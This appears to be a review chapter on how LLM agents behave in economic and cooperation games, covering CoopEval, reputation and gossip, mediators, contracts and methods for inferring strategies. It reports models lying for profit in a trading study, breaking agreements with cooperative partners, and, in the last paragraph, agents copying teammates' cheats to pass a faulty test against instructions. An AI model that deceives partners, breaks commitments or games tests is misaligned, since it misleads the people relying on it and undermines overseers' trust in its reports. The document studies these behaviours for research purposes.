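*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) provides more direct evidence that language models lie when lying is profitable. In the study, agents traded on private information and could post public comments. They were most deceptive and guarded in the first round, and became more open in the last, when revealing the truth could no longer reduce their profits. The study suggests that the agents understood this incentive. Consistent with this, telling them to act strategically made little difference.

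### A factory that can share, hide or falsify its stock

Reinforcement learners start with no concept of honesty, so they can be used to test whether pursuing profit alone leads to truthful communication. Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026), in *Sharing is caring*, trained a factory and a retailer together, each with its own neural network. Here the factory shares information about its current stock with the retailer, whereas in the game of Özer and colleagues the buyer shares a demand forecast with the supplier.

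Wang and colleagues compared four rules for the factory: always share nothing, always tell the truth, always send a random number, or choose among these three each day. Customers wanted about 10 units a day in the high-demand setting and about 2 in the low-demand setting. In half the experiments, each agent's reward depended only on its own profit, and in the other half the reward also included a penalty when the agent's partner ran short. The table shows rewards averaged over ten runs, in the order factory / retailer / total. Wang and colleagues adjusted the results from the experiments with the penalty to make them comparable with the others.

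| Factory's rule | High demand | High demand, with penalty | Low demand | Low demand, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share nothing | 1,696 / −373 / 1,323 | 1,653 / −391 / 1,262 | 43 / −95 / −52 | 5 / 3 / 8 |
| Tell the truth | 1,693 / −376 / 1,317 | 1,636 / −440 / 1,195 | 72 / −191 / −119 | 110 / −88 / 22 |
| Send a random number | 1,711 / −376 / 1,335 | 1,719 / −407 / 1,312 | −6 / −139 / −145 | −10 / −135 / −145 |
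| Choose each day | 1,672 / −361 / 1,311 | 1,651 / −363 / 1,288 | 46 / −174 / −128 | 34 / −89 / −55 |

The retailer buys and sells at the same price, so it mostly makes a loss whatever the factory says.

Wang and colleagues conclude that lying is best when demand is high. But without the penalty, lying raised the total by only 0.9% over sharing nothing, and all four totals were within 2% of each other. With ten runs per setting, differences this small may be due to chance. The differences are probably small because both agents must hold large stocks to meet high demand, so the retailer can do little with the information. The penalty widened the differences, and telling the truth gave the lowest total.

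Wang and colleagues conclude that when demand is low, telling the truth benefits everyone, raising the factory's reward by 158% and the retailer's by 7.5%. These figures compare truth with the penalty to silence without it, so they combine the effects of two changes. When the penalty applies in both cases, telling the truth instead of staying silent raises the factory's reward from 5 to 110 but lowers the retailer's from 3 to −88. Without the penalty, truth again helps the factory and hurts the retailer, but this time the total falls. The title's claim that sharing is caring holds for the total reward in only one of the four settings, and for the retailer's reward in none.

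The retailer's losses are surprising because it could have ignored the information. In the low-demand setting without the penalty, a retailer given the factory's true stock held 5.5 units on average, compared with 9 without that information, and it ran short more often. It may have relied on the factory too much. But its reward also fell when it was given random numbers, so it probably had trouble learning which inputs to use.

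"Lying" is a poor description of the random numbers in any case, because a liar in the forecast game pushes its report in the direction that benefits it, and this factory could not choose which false number to send. When it could choose among the three rules, it told the truth 19% to 31% of the time and sent a random number 25% to 41% of the time. Wang and colleagues compare this to the "madman strategy" of confusing an opponent with irrational behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the factory never learned which rule was best, since picking at random would select each rule a third of the time.

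### Trust or failure to see the incentive

A supplier who believes an inflated report may trust the manufacturer or may not have noticed that the manufacturer gains by exaggerating. Lore and Heydari define *credulity* as placing excessive trust in messages despite knowing the sender's incentives, so a supplier who never noticed the incentive isn't credulous. Similarly, a manufacturer who reports honestly may have passed up a profit or may not have noticed that exaggerating would bring one.

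Researchers can vary the cost of capacity to help work out why a manufacturer reports truthfully. At a cost of 60 with high uncertainty, the manufacturer can gain up to 1,200 by lying, but at a cost of 15 it can gain only 75. A manufacturer that weighs profit against a dislike of deceiving should exaggerate much more in the first case. One that reports truthfully at both costs is either firmly honest or unaware of the incentive. Researchers could then ask it separately which report would earn it the most. If it answers correctly and still reports truthfully, it knows about the incentive.

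Changing the cost of capacity can also test the supplier, if researchers measure how strongly its capacity choice responds to the manufacturer's report. A fall in capacity alone isn't evidence of distrust, because a higher cost lowers the best capacity even for a supplier who fully believes the report. But a supplier who understands the manufacturer's incentive to inflate its forecast should also respond less strongly to high reports when capacity is expensive. One who responds equally at both costs probably hasn't taken that incentive into account.

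When the manufacturer is scripted, researchers know the supplier's best response exactly. If the manufacturer is honest, the supplier should build 205 plus the report. If the manufacturer always adds 60 to the forecast, the supplier should build 145 plus the report, ignoring any limit on what the manufacturer can report. If the reports are random, the supplier should always build 159. The supplier's first decision shows what it expects from a stranger, and its later decisions show whether it learns.

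A supplier needs feedback to learn that the manufacturer exaggerates. If the manufacturer adds 60 units to each forecast it reports, demand falls short of the report by 60 units on average, but the market shock hides this in any single round. After ten rounds in which the supplier sees actual demand, the average shortfall would be about 60, give or take 14, so a careful supplier should have noticed. Researchers can make the exaggeration easier to detect by revealing the true forecast after each round, or impossible to detect by revealing nothing. A supplier that stops believing the reports once it sees the true forecasts had not foreseen the exaggeration. If it continues to take the reports at face value, it either can't use the evidence or trusts the manufacturer in spite of it. Researchers could tell which by asking it to predict the next true forecast from the next report.

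## The same dilemmas with reputation, mediators and contracts

An agent that defects in a one-shot dilemma may do so out of habit or because the payoffs make defection the best choice. To find out which, researchers can keep the dilemma's payoffs the same and add a rule that can make cooperation the better choice. An agent that then starts cooperating is responding to incentives. One that keeps defecting may do so out of habit, or because it misunderstands the rule or doubts that the other players will respond to it.

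*CoopEval*, by Tewolde and colleagues, is the broadest test of this kind. It combines four dilemmas, including the simultaneous version of the trust game, with four kinds of added rule, or *mechanism*: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. The six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which was entered twice, once with reasoning and once without. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its own total points and labelled the moves A0, A1 and so on, without naming the game.

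### The Traveler's Dilemma

Three of the four games are familiar: the Prisoner's Dilemma (payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0), a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, and the simultaneous trust game. The fourth is the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. Two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 5. If the claims match, each player receives that amount. If they differ, both players receive the lower claim, with 2 added for the player who made it and 2 subtracted for the other. The table shows what a player earns.

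| Player's claim | Partner claims 2 | Partner claims 3 | Partner claims 4 | Partner claims 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Two players who both claim 5 earn 5 each, but either could earn 6 by claiming 4. A claim of 4 never earns less than a claim of 5, so a self-interested player has no reason to claim 5. If neither player will claim 5, a claim of 3 never earns less than a claim of 4. If neither will claim 4 or 5, a claim of 2 always earns more than a claim of 3. Both players therefore claim 2 and earn 2 each.

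Each step of this undercutting requires a player to assume more about the partner. Self-interest alone is enough reason to give up 5, but going down to 2 makes sense only if the player expects the partner to claim low too. A self-interested player's claim therefore gives some evidence of what that player expects, unlike a defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### How each mechanism works

Under *repetition*, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see what everyone did in the last three rounds. That probability is high enough that retaliation can sustain cooperation in all four games.

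Under *reputation*, players change partners at random every round but can see a new partner's record. This allows *indirect reciprocity*, where an agent helps one partner so that others are more likely to help it later. Tewolde and colleagues tested two forms of reputation. In the basic form, an agent sees only its partner's recent games. In the fuller form, it also sees the earlier games of its partner's past partners, and of those players' own past partners.

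The fuller record helps an agent interpret a defection. Suppose agent A defects against agent B because B has been exploiting others. The basic record shows A's next partner only that A defected, so the partner may punish A. The fuller record also shows what B had done, so the partner can excuse A.

A *mediator* is a program that plays on behalf of everyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all players know in advance. Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, they earn 2 each. A player who delegates alone earns what it would have earned by defecting, so delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too.

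A *contract* attaches a payment to each action and takes effect only if every player signs it. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. A lone defector then ends with 3 − 2 = 1, and its partner ends with 0 + 2 = 2. If both defect, the payments cancel and each earns 1. Under this contract, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does.

Tewolde and colleagues had the agents design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and the program picked at random among the proposals with the most votes.

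### Results in mixed company

The scores below are average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, the score equals the share of cooperative moves. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | All four |
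|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, basic record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about 20% of the time in the public goods game and about half the time in the other games. The newer models often cooperated once a mediator or contract made it worthwhile, so their defection depended on the incentives.

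The models were instructed to maximise their own points, so defecting in the bare game was the correct way to follow the prompt. Their defection is weak evidence of how they would behave without that instruction. The experiment tests whether an agent with a selfish goal can recognise when cooperation serves that goal.

Mediators and contracts probably did best because an agent's decision to cooperate depends less on its beliefs about others. Cooperating is the best choice against any partner under the example contract, but under repetition or reputation it benefits an agent only if enough of the other players also reward cooperation and punish defection.

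The agents also designed most agreements well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts gave players no reason to free ride. One good proposal was often enough, since all players could vote for it.

Weaker models had trouble even with a good proposal. GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediators, compared with 0.76 or more for Claude, GPT-5.2 and both versions of Gemini. In some games, it identified delegating as the best move in its reasoning but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

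Each combination of models, game and mechanism had only three runs, so the averages over many pairings are more reliable than the scores of single models. Claude, for example, averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. But the standard error was 0.62, so one or two unfavorable contracts may explain the whole shortfall.

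### When better-earning models spread

*Replicator dynamics* describes how a population changes as users switch to models that earn more, using the equation

rate of change of *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*),

where *x*ᵢ is the share of type *i* in the population, *f*ᵢ is its average payoff against the current population, and *f̄* is the average payoff of everyone. Types that earn more than average grow, and the others shrink. No agent learns anything in this process, since only the shares change.

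Suppose a share *x* of a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma uses tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. If the game lasts one round, tit-for-tat just cooperates, so defectors take over. If each round has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another, tit-for-tat players average 0.8 + 1.2*x* per round and defectors average 1 + 0.4*x*. Tit-for-tat then spreads if it starts with more than a quarter of the population and dies out if it starts with less.

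Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six agents and ran 1,000 steps of a similar process. Without a mechanism, the score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative agents disappeared. It rose to 0.99 under repetition and to 1.00 under both mediators and contracts. They didn't test reputation this way because the process requires a payoff for each pairing of models, and under reputation all the models play in one mixed group.

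The rise under repetition is the most striking, because repetition involves no binding commitment, but it doesn't show that selection always favours cooperation. Four of the six starting agents were fairly capable, and a population with more defectors might have moved towards defection, as in the tit-for-tat example. In the collective-risk game, selection in small populations favoured a model that gave less than its share. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), which applies replicator dynamics to language-model personas in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, also finds more than one possible end point when the agents can't communicate. Allowing communication changed which persona usually took over.

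### Why reputation did poorly

In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among self-interested players. Tewolde and colleagues prove this using strategies like grim trigger. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, as in the ordinary repeated game.

Theory also seems to favour the fuller record when the history is unlimited. Players can then follow a rule called *standing*, under which an agent's reputation suffers only if it defects against a partner in good standing. Punishing a defector therefore doesn't damage the punisher's reputation, so the threat of punishment is credible. But the experiment showed only the last three rounds, and for histories that short the proof gives both forms of reputation the same weaker guarantee. This makes the fuller record's lower score less surprising.

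The evidence that the fuller record did harm is also weak. Nearly two thirds of the gap between the two forms comes from the trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of record length and continuation probability, and both forms average 0.44 across the five. It is safer to conclude that the extra history didn't help.

Both forms of reputation may have done so much worse than repetition because free riding seems easier to get away with when partners keep changing, as Tewolde and colleagues note. The models may also have had trouble with long histories. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this only to explain why reputation worked better with shorter records, but Liu and colleagues found in *The Memory Curse* that longer histories often reduce cooperation. When fixed partners played the Traveler's Dilemma repeatedly in that study, five of the seven models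 made fewer top claims as the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, and the share of top claims by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 89% to 8%. But the records in CoopEval covered only two to four rounds, and varying their length made little difference under repetition. The branching text of the fuller record may have been hard to follow, but this can't explain the poor results with the basic record.

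Tewolde and colleagues ran the Stag Hunt as a check, and the results are further evidence that the agents were not simply failing to read the records. The agents averaged 3.7 out of 5 points without a mechanism and 4.9 to 5.0 with reputation, which was higher than with any other mechanism. Reputation therefore seems to work when cooperating with a cooperator is already the best response, and to fail when an agent can gain by exploiting one.

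The agents' stated reasons suggest that distrust played a part. GPT-5.2 used 15 categories to classify the written reasoning of every agent except the version of Gemini without reasoning. Under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies in 58% of decisions, a higher share than under any other mechanism. They occasionally mentioned reciprocity under repetition but not under reputation. Across all mechanisms, agents most often cited their own payoff and equilibrium play, but the prompt had asked them to be selfish, and the reasons they wrote may not be what drove their decisions.

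The agents' behavior fits this account. Under reputation, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Cooperating therefore did little to earn an agent better treatment, which removed the main incentive to cooperate.

When partners change, punishment can also spread through a population instead of staying within a fixed pair. Suppose 10% of moves are defections, scattered at random, and every agent then starts to defect against any partner that defected in its last three rounds. About 27% of partners have such a record, so defections rise to about 27% of moves in the next round, then to about 41% and 61%. The fuller record would stop the spread if agents used it to excuse justified punishments, but the agents in CoopEval apparently did not.

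With the basic record, the agents scored 0.54 in the Prisoner's Dilemma at a continuation probability of 0.7 but only 0.32 at 0.9, although cooperation should be more attractive when the game is likely to last longer. The scoring may partly explain this. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each round by the probability that the game would reach it, so the first round counts for about 30% of the score at 0.7 and little more than 10% at 0.9. Because agents cooperated more with partners who had no history, the score would be higher at 0.7 even if they played identically in both conditions.

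### Reputation through gossip

Reputation did much better in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, where Zhu and colleagues used a *donation game* as well as the investment game. In each round, a donor can give up *c* to give another agent a larger benefit *b*. Each agent then switches roles and moves on to a new partner, and no pair meets twice. If everyone refuses to help known defectors, a donor who refuses to help a partner in good standing saves *c* now but loses *b* in the next round. Donating is therefore worthwhile if γ*b* is at least *c*, where γ is the discount factor.

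Without gossip, six of the eight models never donated, and GPT-4o Mini donated most often, at 36%. When recipients could gossip by posting public messages about their donors, every model donated at least 60% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning went from 0% to 100%. Kimi-K2, which had invested nothing in the investment game even with gossip, donated 73% of the time. When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as theory predicts, while some of the other models kept donating.

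Zhu and colleagues then replaced the messages with a 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply unless the prompt specified which number was good, and even then several models did worse than with messages. A written judgement such as praise or criticism may help agents agree on what counts as bad behaviour. The agents in CoopEval had only a record of moves and payoffs, and each had to judge it alone.

This may explain much of the difference between the two studies, but Zhu and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.99, reminded agents that messages could affect their future treatment, and filled each group with a single model. Each agent made only four donation decisions per run. Adding gossip to the mixed groups in CoopEval would show how much of the improvement comes from the messages.

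Agents can also lie in public messages. Zhu and colleagues added two attackers who always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping agents who kept defecting.

The earlier *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) combined reputation with selection. Groups of agents played a donor game for ten generations. The top-earning half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those on Gemini 1.5. However, selection may not be the cause, because, as *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points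 out, new agents might have written steadily more or less cooperative strategies even if the survivors had been picked at random.

Groups larger than two need a stricter reputation rule than pairs do. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) shows that under every stable rule that sustains cooperation in its model, players help only if everyone in the group has a good reputation. If 10% of players have a bad reputation, a player in a group of three meets at least one of them 19% of the time, so a few such players can block a lot of cooperation. The study also finds that current language models are too forgiving when they assign reputations, which would let free riders keep a good reputation. The agents in CoopEval, by contrast, treated even cooperators with suspicion.

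Agents may not need a history to cooperate. In an experiment by Kundu and colleagues, agents saw only a score for how similar their partner was to them. Such scores can lead agents to cooperate, possibly because an agent has a reason to cooperate if it expects a similar partner to make the same choice.

### Mediators that punish less

The example mediator defects whenever a player stays out, which can waste points in larger groups. In CoopEval's public goods game, suppose two players delegate and the third free rides. If the mediator contributes for the two who delegated, they earn 1 each and the free rider earns 2. If it withholds their contributions, all three earn 1. Withholding gives the free rider a reason to delegate, but if the free rider still stays out, the group earns one point less in total.

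McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, argue that such punishment tends to hurt everyone. Their mediator instead tries to help those who delegate without making any of them worse off. It greatly increased total welfare in randomly generated games and in a game where reinforcement learners moved around a world. When the mediator's model of what the agents wanted was wrong, the results fell gradually to the level without a mediator, because nobody had to delegate.

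Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the other agents and rewarded it with the total earnings of those who had committed to it. Every few steps, each agent could commit again or play for itself, so the mediator had to keep making commitment worthwhile.

### Contracts with and without enforcement

Reinforcement learners can use contracts too. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, prove that if players can see the full state of a game and have a rich enough set of contracts, every *subgame-perfect* equilibrium gives the group the highest total payoff. In such an equilibrium, each player's plan remains a best response at every point the game could reach. This result is stronger than CoopEval's theorem, under which players may still all reject the contract and defect. It therefore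 matters who can offer a contract and who must accept it. Earlier theoretical work found that side payments don't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma if each player can commit to them without the other's agreement.

In more complex games, agents must also work out what to promise. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of language models cross a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. In one version, a player could promise to use its own chips for some of its partner's later moves and then break the promise. The researchers found that letting players first negotiate contracts that the program enforced could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did.

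Contracts seem to need enforcement. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks, with nothing to stop either side from breaking it. The agents broke agreements with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, even when the contract was easy to fulfil. Instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives to comply, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents earned significantly less.

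## How a strategy is inferred from play

A strategy specifies a move after every possible history, but a record of play contains only the histories that occurred. So if two copies of a model always cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an observer can't tell whether they are playing tit-for-tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation. Lower cooperation rates are ambiguous too, because tit-for-tat cooperates about half the time against a partner who moves at random, and so does a player who flips a coin.

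### A script that separates the strategies

A scripted partner can supply the missing histories. The one below defects in rounds 3 and 6 and otherwise cooperates.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scripted partner* | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
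| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C |

The partner's defection in round 3 separates always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger by round 5. But grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift still make the same move in round 6, and they differ only after the partner defects a second time. A script can therefore distinguish only the strategies its designers had in mind.

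Scripts also make comparisons between models fair, because every model faces the same partner. In cross-play, a model that defects provokes retaliation, so its record contains few rounds in which the partner has just cooperated. Cross-play is still needed to test whether cooperation lasts with a partner that adapts and isn't a copy of the model. Affonso used up to 13 scripts in the Prisoner's Dilemma and also had 16 of the 25 models play one another.

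### Cooperation after each outcome

The simplest analysis groups rounds by what happened in the previous round and calculates each group's cooperation rate. Affonso grouped them by the partner's last move. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% after a partner defected. The figures were 77.5% and 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.1% and 1.0% for GPT-5 Nano. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%).

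Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to grim trigger because they almost never cooperated right after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does so either. The two strategies differ in whether a player that has retaliated cooperates again once its partner does. Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate of cooperation after its partner cooperated might suggest a grudge, but part of the gap comes from the model defecting in every final round. A tit-for-tat player that did the same would cooperate after cooperation only 89% of the time against a partner who always cooperated.

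Sorting by both players' last moves gives more information. Write *p*(CD) for the chance of cooperating after the player cooperated and the partner defected, and so on. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, combine the four probabilities into three contrasts:

- reciprocity = ½ [*p*(CC) + *p*(DC) − *p*(CD) − *p*(DD)]
- persistence = ½ [*p*(CC) + *p*(CD) − *p*(DC) − *p*(DD)]
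- matching = ½ [*p*(CC) + *p*(DD) − *p*(CD) − *p*(DC)]

Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on matching and persistence. Win-stay lose-shift scores 1 on matching and 0 on the other two, and grim trigger scores ½ on all three. All five commercial models that Han and colleagues tested scored higher on persistence than on reciprocity, which suggests that they repeated their own moves more than they responded to their partner's.

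Pooling games weakens this conclusion. If half the players in a pool always cooperate and half always defect, the pool scores 1 on persistence even though no player responds to anything. The data contained something like this mixture, since Qwen and Grok often cooperated throughout one game and defected throughout another. Half the agents were also instructed to be cooperative and half to be selfish. Separate estimates for each instruction would remove part of the problem.

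### Fitting and classifying strategies

Researchers can also start from a list of known strategies and look for the closest fit:

1. For each strategy, work out the move it would have made in every round, given the history up to that point.
2. Count the rounds in which the agent did something else.
3. Choose the strategy with the fewest mismatches, allowing for some rate of error.

If a player follows a strategy but makes a mistake with probability ε in each round, a particular record with *k* mismatches in *n* rounds has probability ε*ᵏ*(1 − ε)*ⁿ⁻ᵏ*. With a 5% error rate, only about 60% of true tit-for-tat players would play ten rounds without a mismatch.

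Han and colleagues compared 20,000 ten-round records with four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Except at the two smallest payoff scales, the share of records that fitted exactly one strategy ranged from 3.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 53.6% for Qwen3-235B. A neural network picked the most similar strategy for records that fitted none. Han and colleagues treat the labels only as resemblances, because about 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay lose-shift labels came from such records. They also left out grim trigger, and a grim-trigger player whose partner defected once and then cooperated would match win-stay lose-shift perfectly.

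An earlier study by the same group, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), relied more heavily on trained classifiers. The researchers simulated players following the same four strategies, with and without a 5% error rate, and trained several classifiers to recognise each strategy. The best classifier, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time), correctly identified the strategies of about 94% of the error-prone players. The researchers then applied it to ten-round games between language models and kept the labels to which it gave a probability above 0.9.

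Win-stay lose-shift was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). The most common label was always cooperate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%) and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9%). The classifier's 94% accuracy doesn't apply to these results, because it was measured on simulated players that followed one of the four strategies. The classifier must choose one of those four even when a model follows none of them, and it can assign a wrong label with high confidence.

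The labels also depended on the method. When Huynh and colleagues counted every strategy that fitted a record, Arabic prompts produced the most unconditional defection, followed by Vietnamese. In an alternative analysis, apparently based on the classifier's labels alone, English produced the most unconditional defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation. Because the ranking can change this much with the method, it is too early to explain it by the cultures behind the languages.

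Huynh and colleagues also ran a three-player public goods game but did not classify the agents' strategies. They report that cooperation rose with the multiplier and that the three agents increasingly chose the same action, usually free riding, as the game went on. A classifier for group games would need new categories, since a conditional cooperator might contribute if one other player does or only if both do.

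### A fixed depth of reasoning

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tests whether a model's play reflects a fixed depth of reasoning. In the *beauty contest*, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. A *level-0* player doesn't reason about the others and picks 50 on average. A level-1 player expects this and picks 33.3, a level-2 player picks 22.2, and so on towards the equilibrium of 0. Human players pick about 37 on average.

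The study used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Guesses mostly fell as the models grew, but the largest picked 44.4 almost every time. That guess is two steps of reasoning down from 100 but less than one step down from 50, so the depth of reasoning inferred for the model depends on the assumed starting point.

The same models played a ten-round public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens per player in each round. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. No combination of settings reproduced the human decline. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but with one exception it did not give less in the final round when the prompt identified it. The study concludes that the models retrieve a level of play associated with the type of game and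 stick to it, without revising their beliefs or reasoning backwards from the end.

The flat contributions are weak evidence that the models don't respond to others. When the largest model in the study was told the others' average contribution, each extra token in that average raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, about as much as for people who cooperate conditionally. Suppose every player gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average. A group that starts at 10 tokens each will stay at 10, even though the players are all responding to each other. The missing drop in the final round is better evidence that the models don't plan.

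Larger models change their play at the end of a game. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 100% in the first round to 57% in the last. Several models in the collective-risk game also stopped giving once the outcome was settled. A fixed level of cooperation therefore describes one family of small, older models better than it describes LLM agents in general. However, Gemini's drop takes only one step of backward reasoning, and advice to defect in the last round is common in writing about the game.

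### What else can change the result

**Payoff scale.** Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves every best response unchanged, so in theory it should not affect play. Han and colleagues tested this with a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They told each agent either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns give the cooperation rate under the cooperative instruction minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

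| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Effect of instruction, factor 0.1 or less | Effect of instruction, factor 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

The range between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates can never be negative, and chance alone can make it positive, so Han and colleagues also shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times. For every model, the shuffled data almost never produced a range as wide as the real one. A cooperation rate measured at a single scale is therefore hard to interpret, and researchers should test several scales.

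Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish, at both small and large payoffs. They may have mistaken the penalties for rewards. With penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, Option A is defection and Option B is cooperation. If the same numbers are read as rewards, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the two options swap roles. A selfish agent that made this mistake would pick B, and the researchers would record it as cooperating.

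Han and colleagues don't establish why the instruction had the opposite effect. But Huynh and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties in Vietnamese when the payoffs were a tenth of their normal size. Researchers can check for this mistake by asking the model before play which outcome is best for it, and by repeating the game with the payoffs stated as gains.

In the three-player game, the gap between English and Vietnamese reached 29 percentage points when the agents had cooperative instructions. In the study by Han and colleagues, the effect of payoff scale differed about twofold between languages within each model. However, their Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told agents to maximise a reward, which could cause the misreading described above. A fair comparison needs translations that state the same goal.

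Describing the public goods game as cooperative or competitive had no significant average effect on the Qwen 2.5 models, but a competitive description raised the contributions of smaller models and lowered those of larger ones. Affonso controlled for the names of the moves by using random pairs of letters and shuffling their order. To control for how the game is described, researchers need to repeat the same payoffs under several descriptions.

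Despite the random letters, a model could still recognise Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, probably the best-known version. Researchers have no direct measure of how much this matters. Recall may be why the largest Qwen model contributed more in games without a fixed end, since it ignored the final round when there was one. One possible control is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer is wrong. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 6, defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating, and a model that still calls defection dominant is probably repeating a memorised answer.

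**Variation between runs.** Forty games of ten rounds give 400 decisions by one player, but decisions within a game are not independent. If they were, a cooperation rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If each game were all cooperation or all defection, the margin would be about 15. Han and colleagues therefore resampled whole games when they estimated uncertainty. The nine frontier models in Affonso's study played each scripted partner only once in each type of game, so small differences between the models are weak evidence of a real difference.

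### What stated reasons add

A model's written reasoning can suggest why it made a move. In Affonso's data, the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. This fits the idea that they cooperated to protect later payoffs. But written reasoning can leave out what caused a choice, so researchers get better evidence by changing whatever the stated reason refers to and checking whether the choice changes.

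Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, inferred agents' strategies from how they handled programming tasks. Each agent received a problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an honest agent could either fail it or report the fault. Agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Those that copied a teammate's cheat often wrote that the record showed the approach had been accepted.

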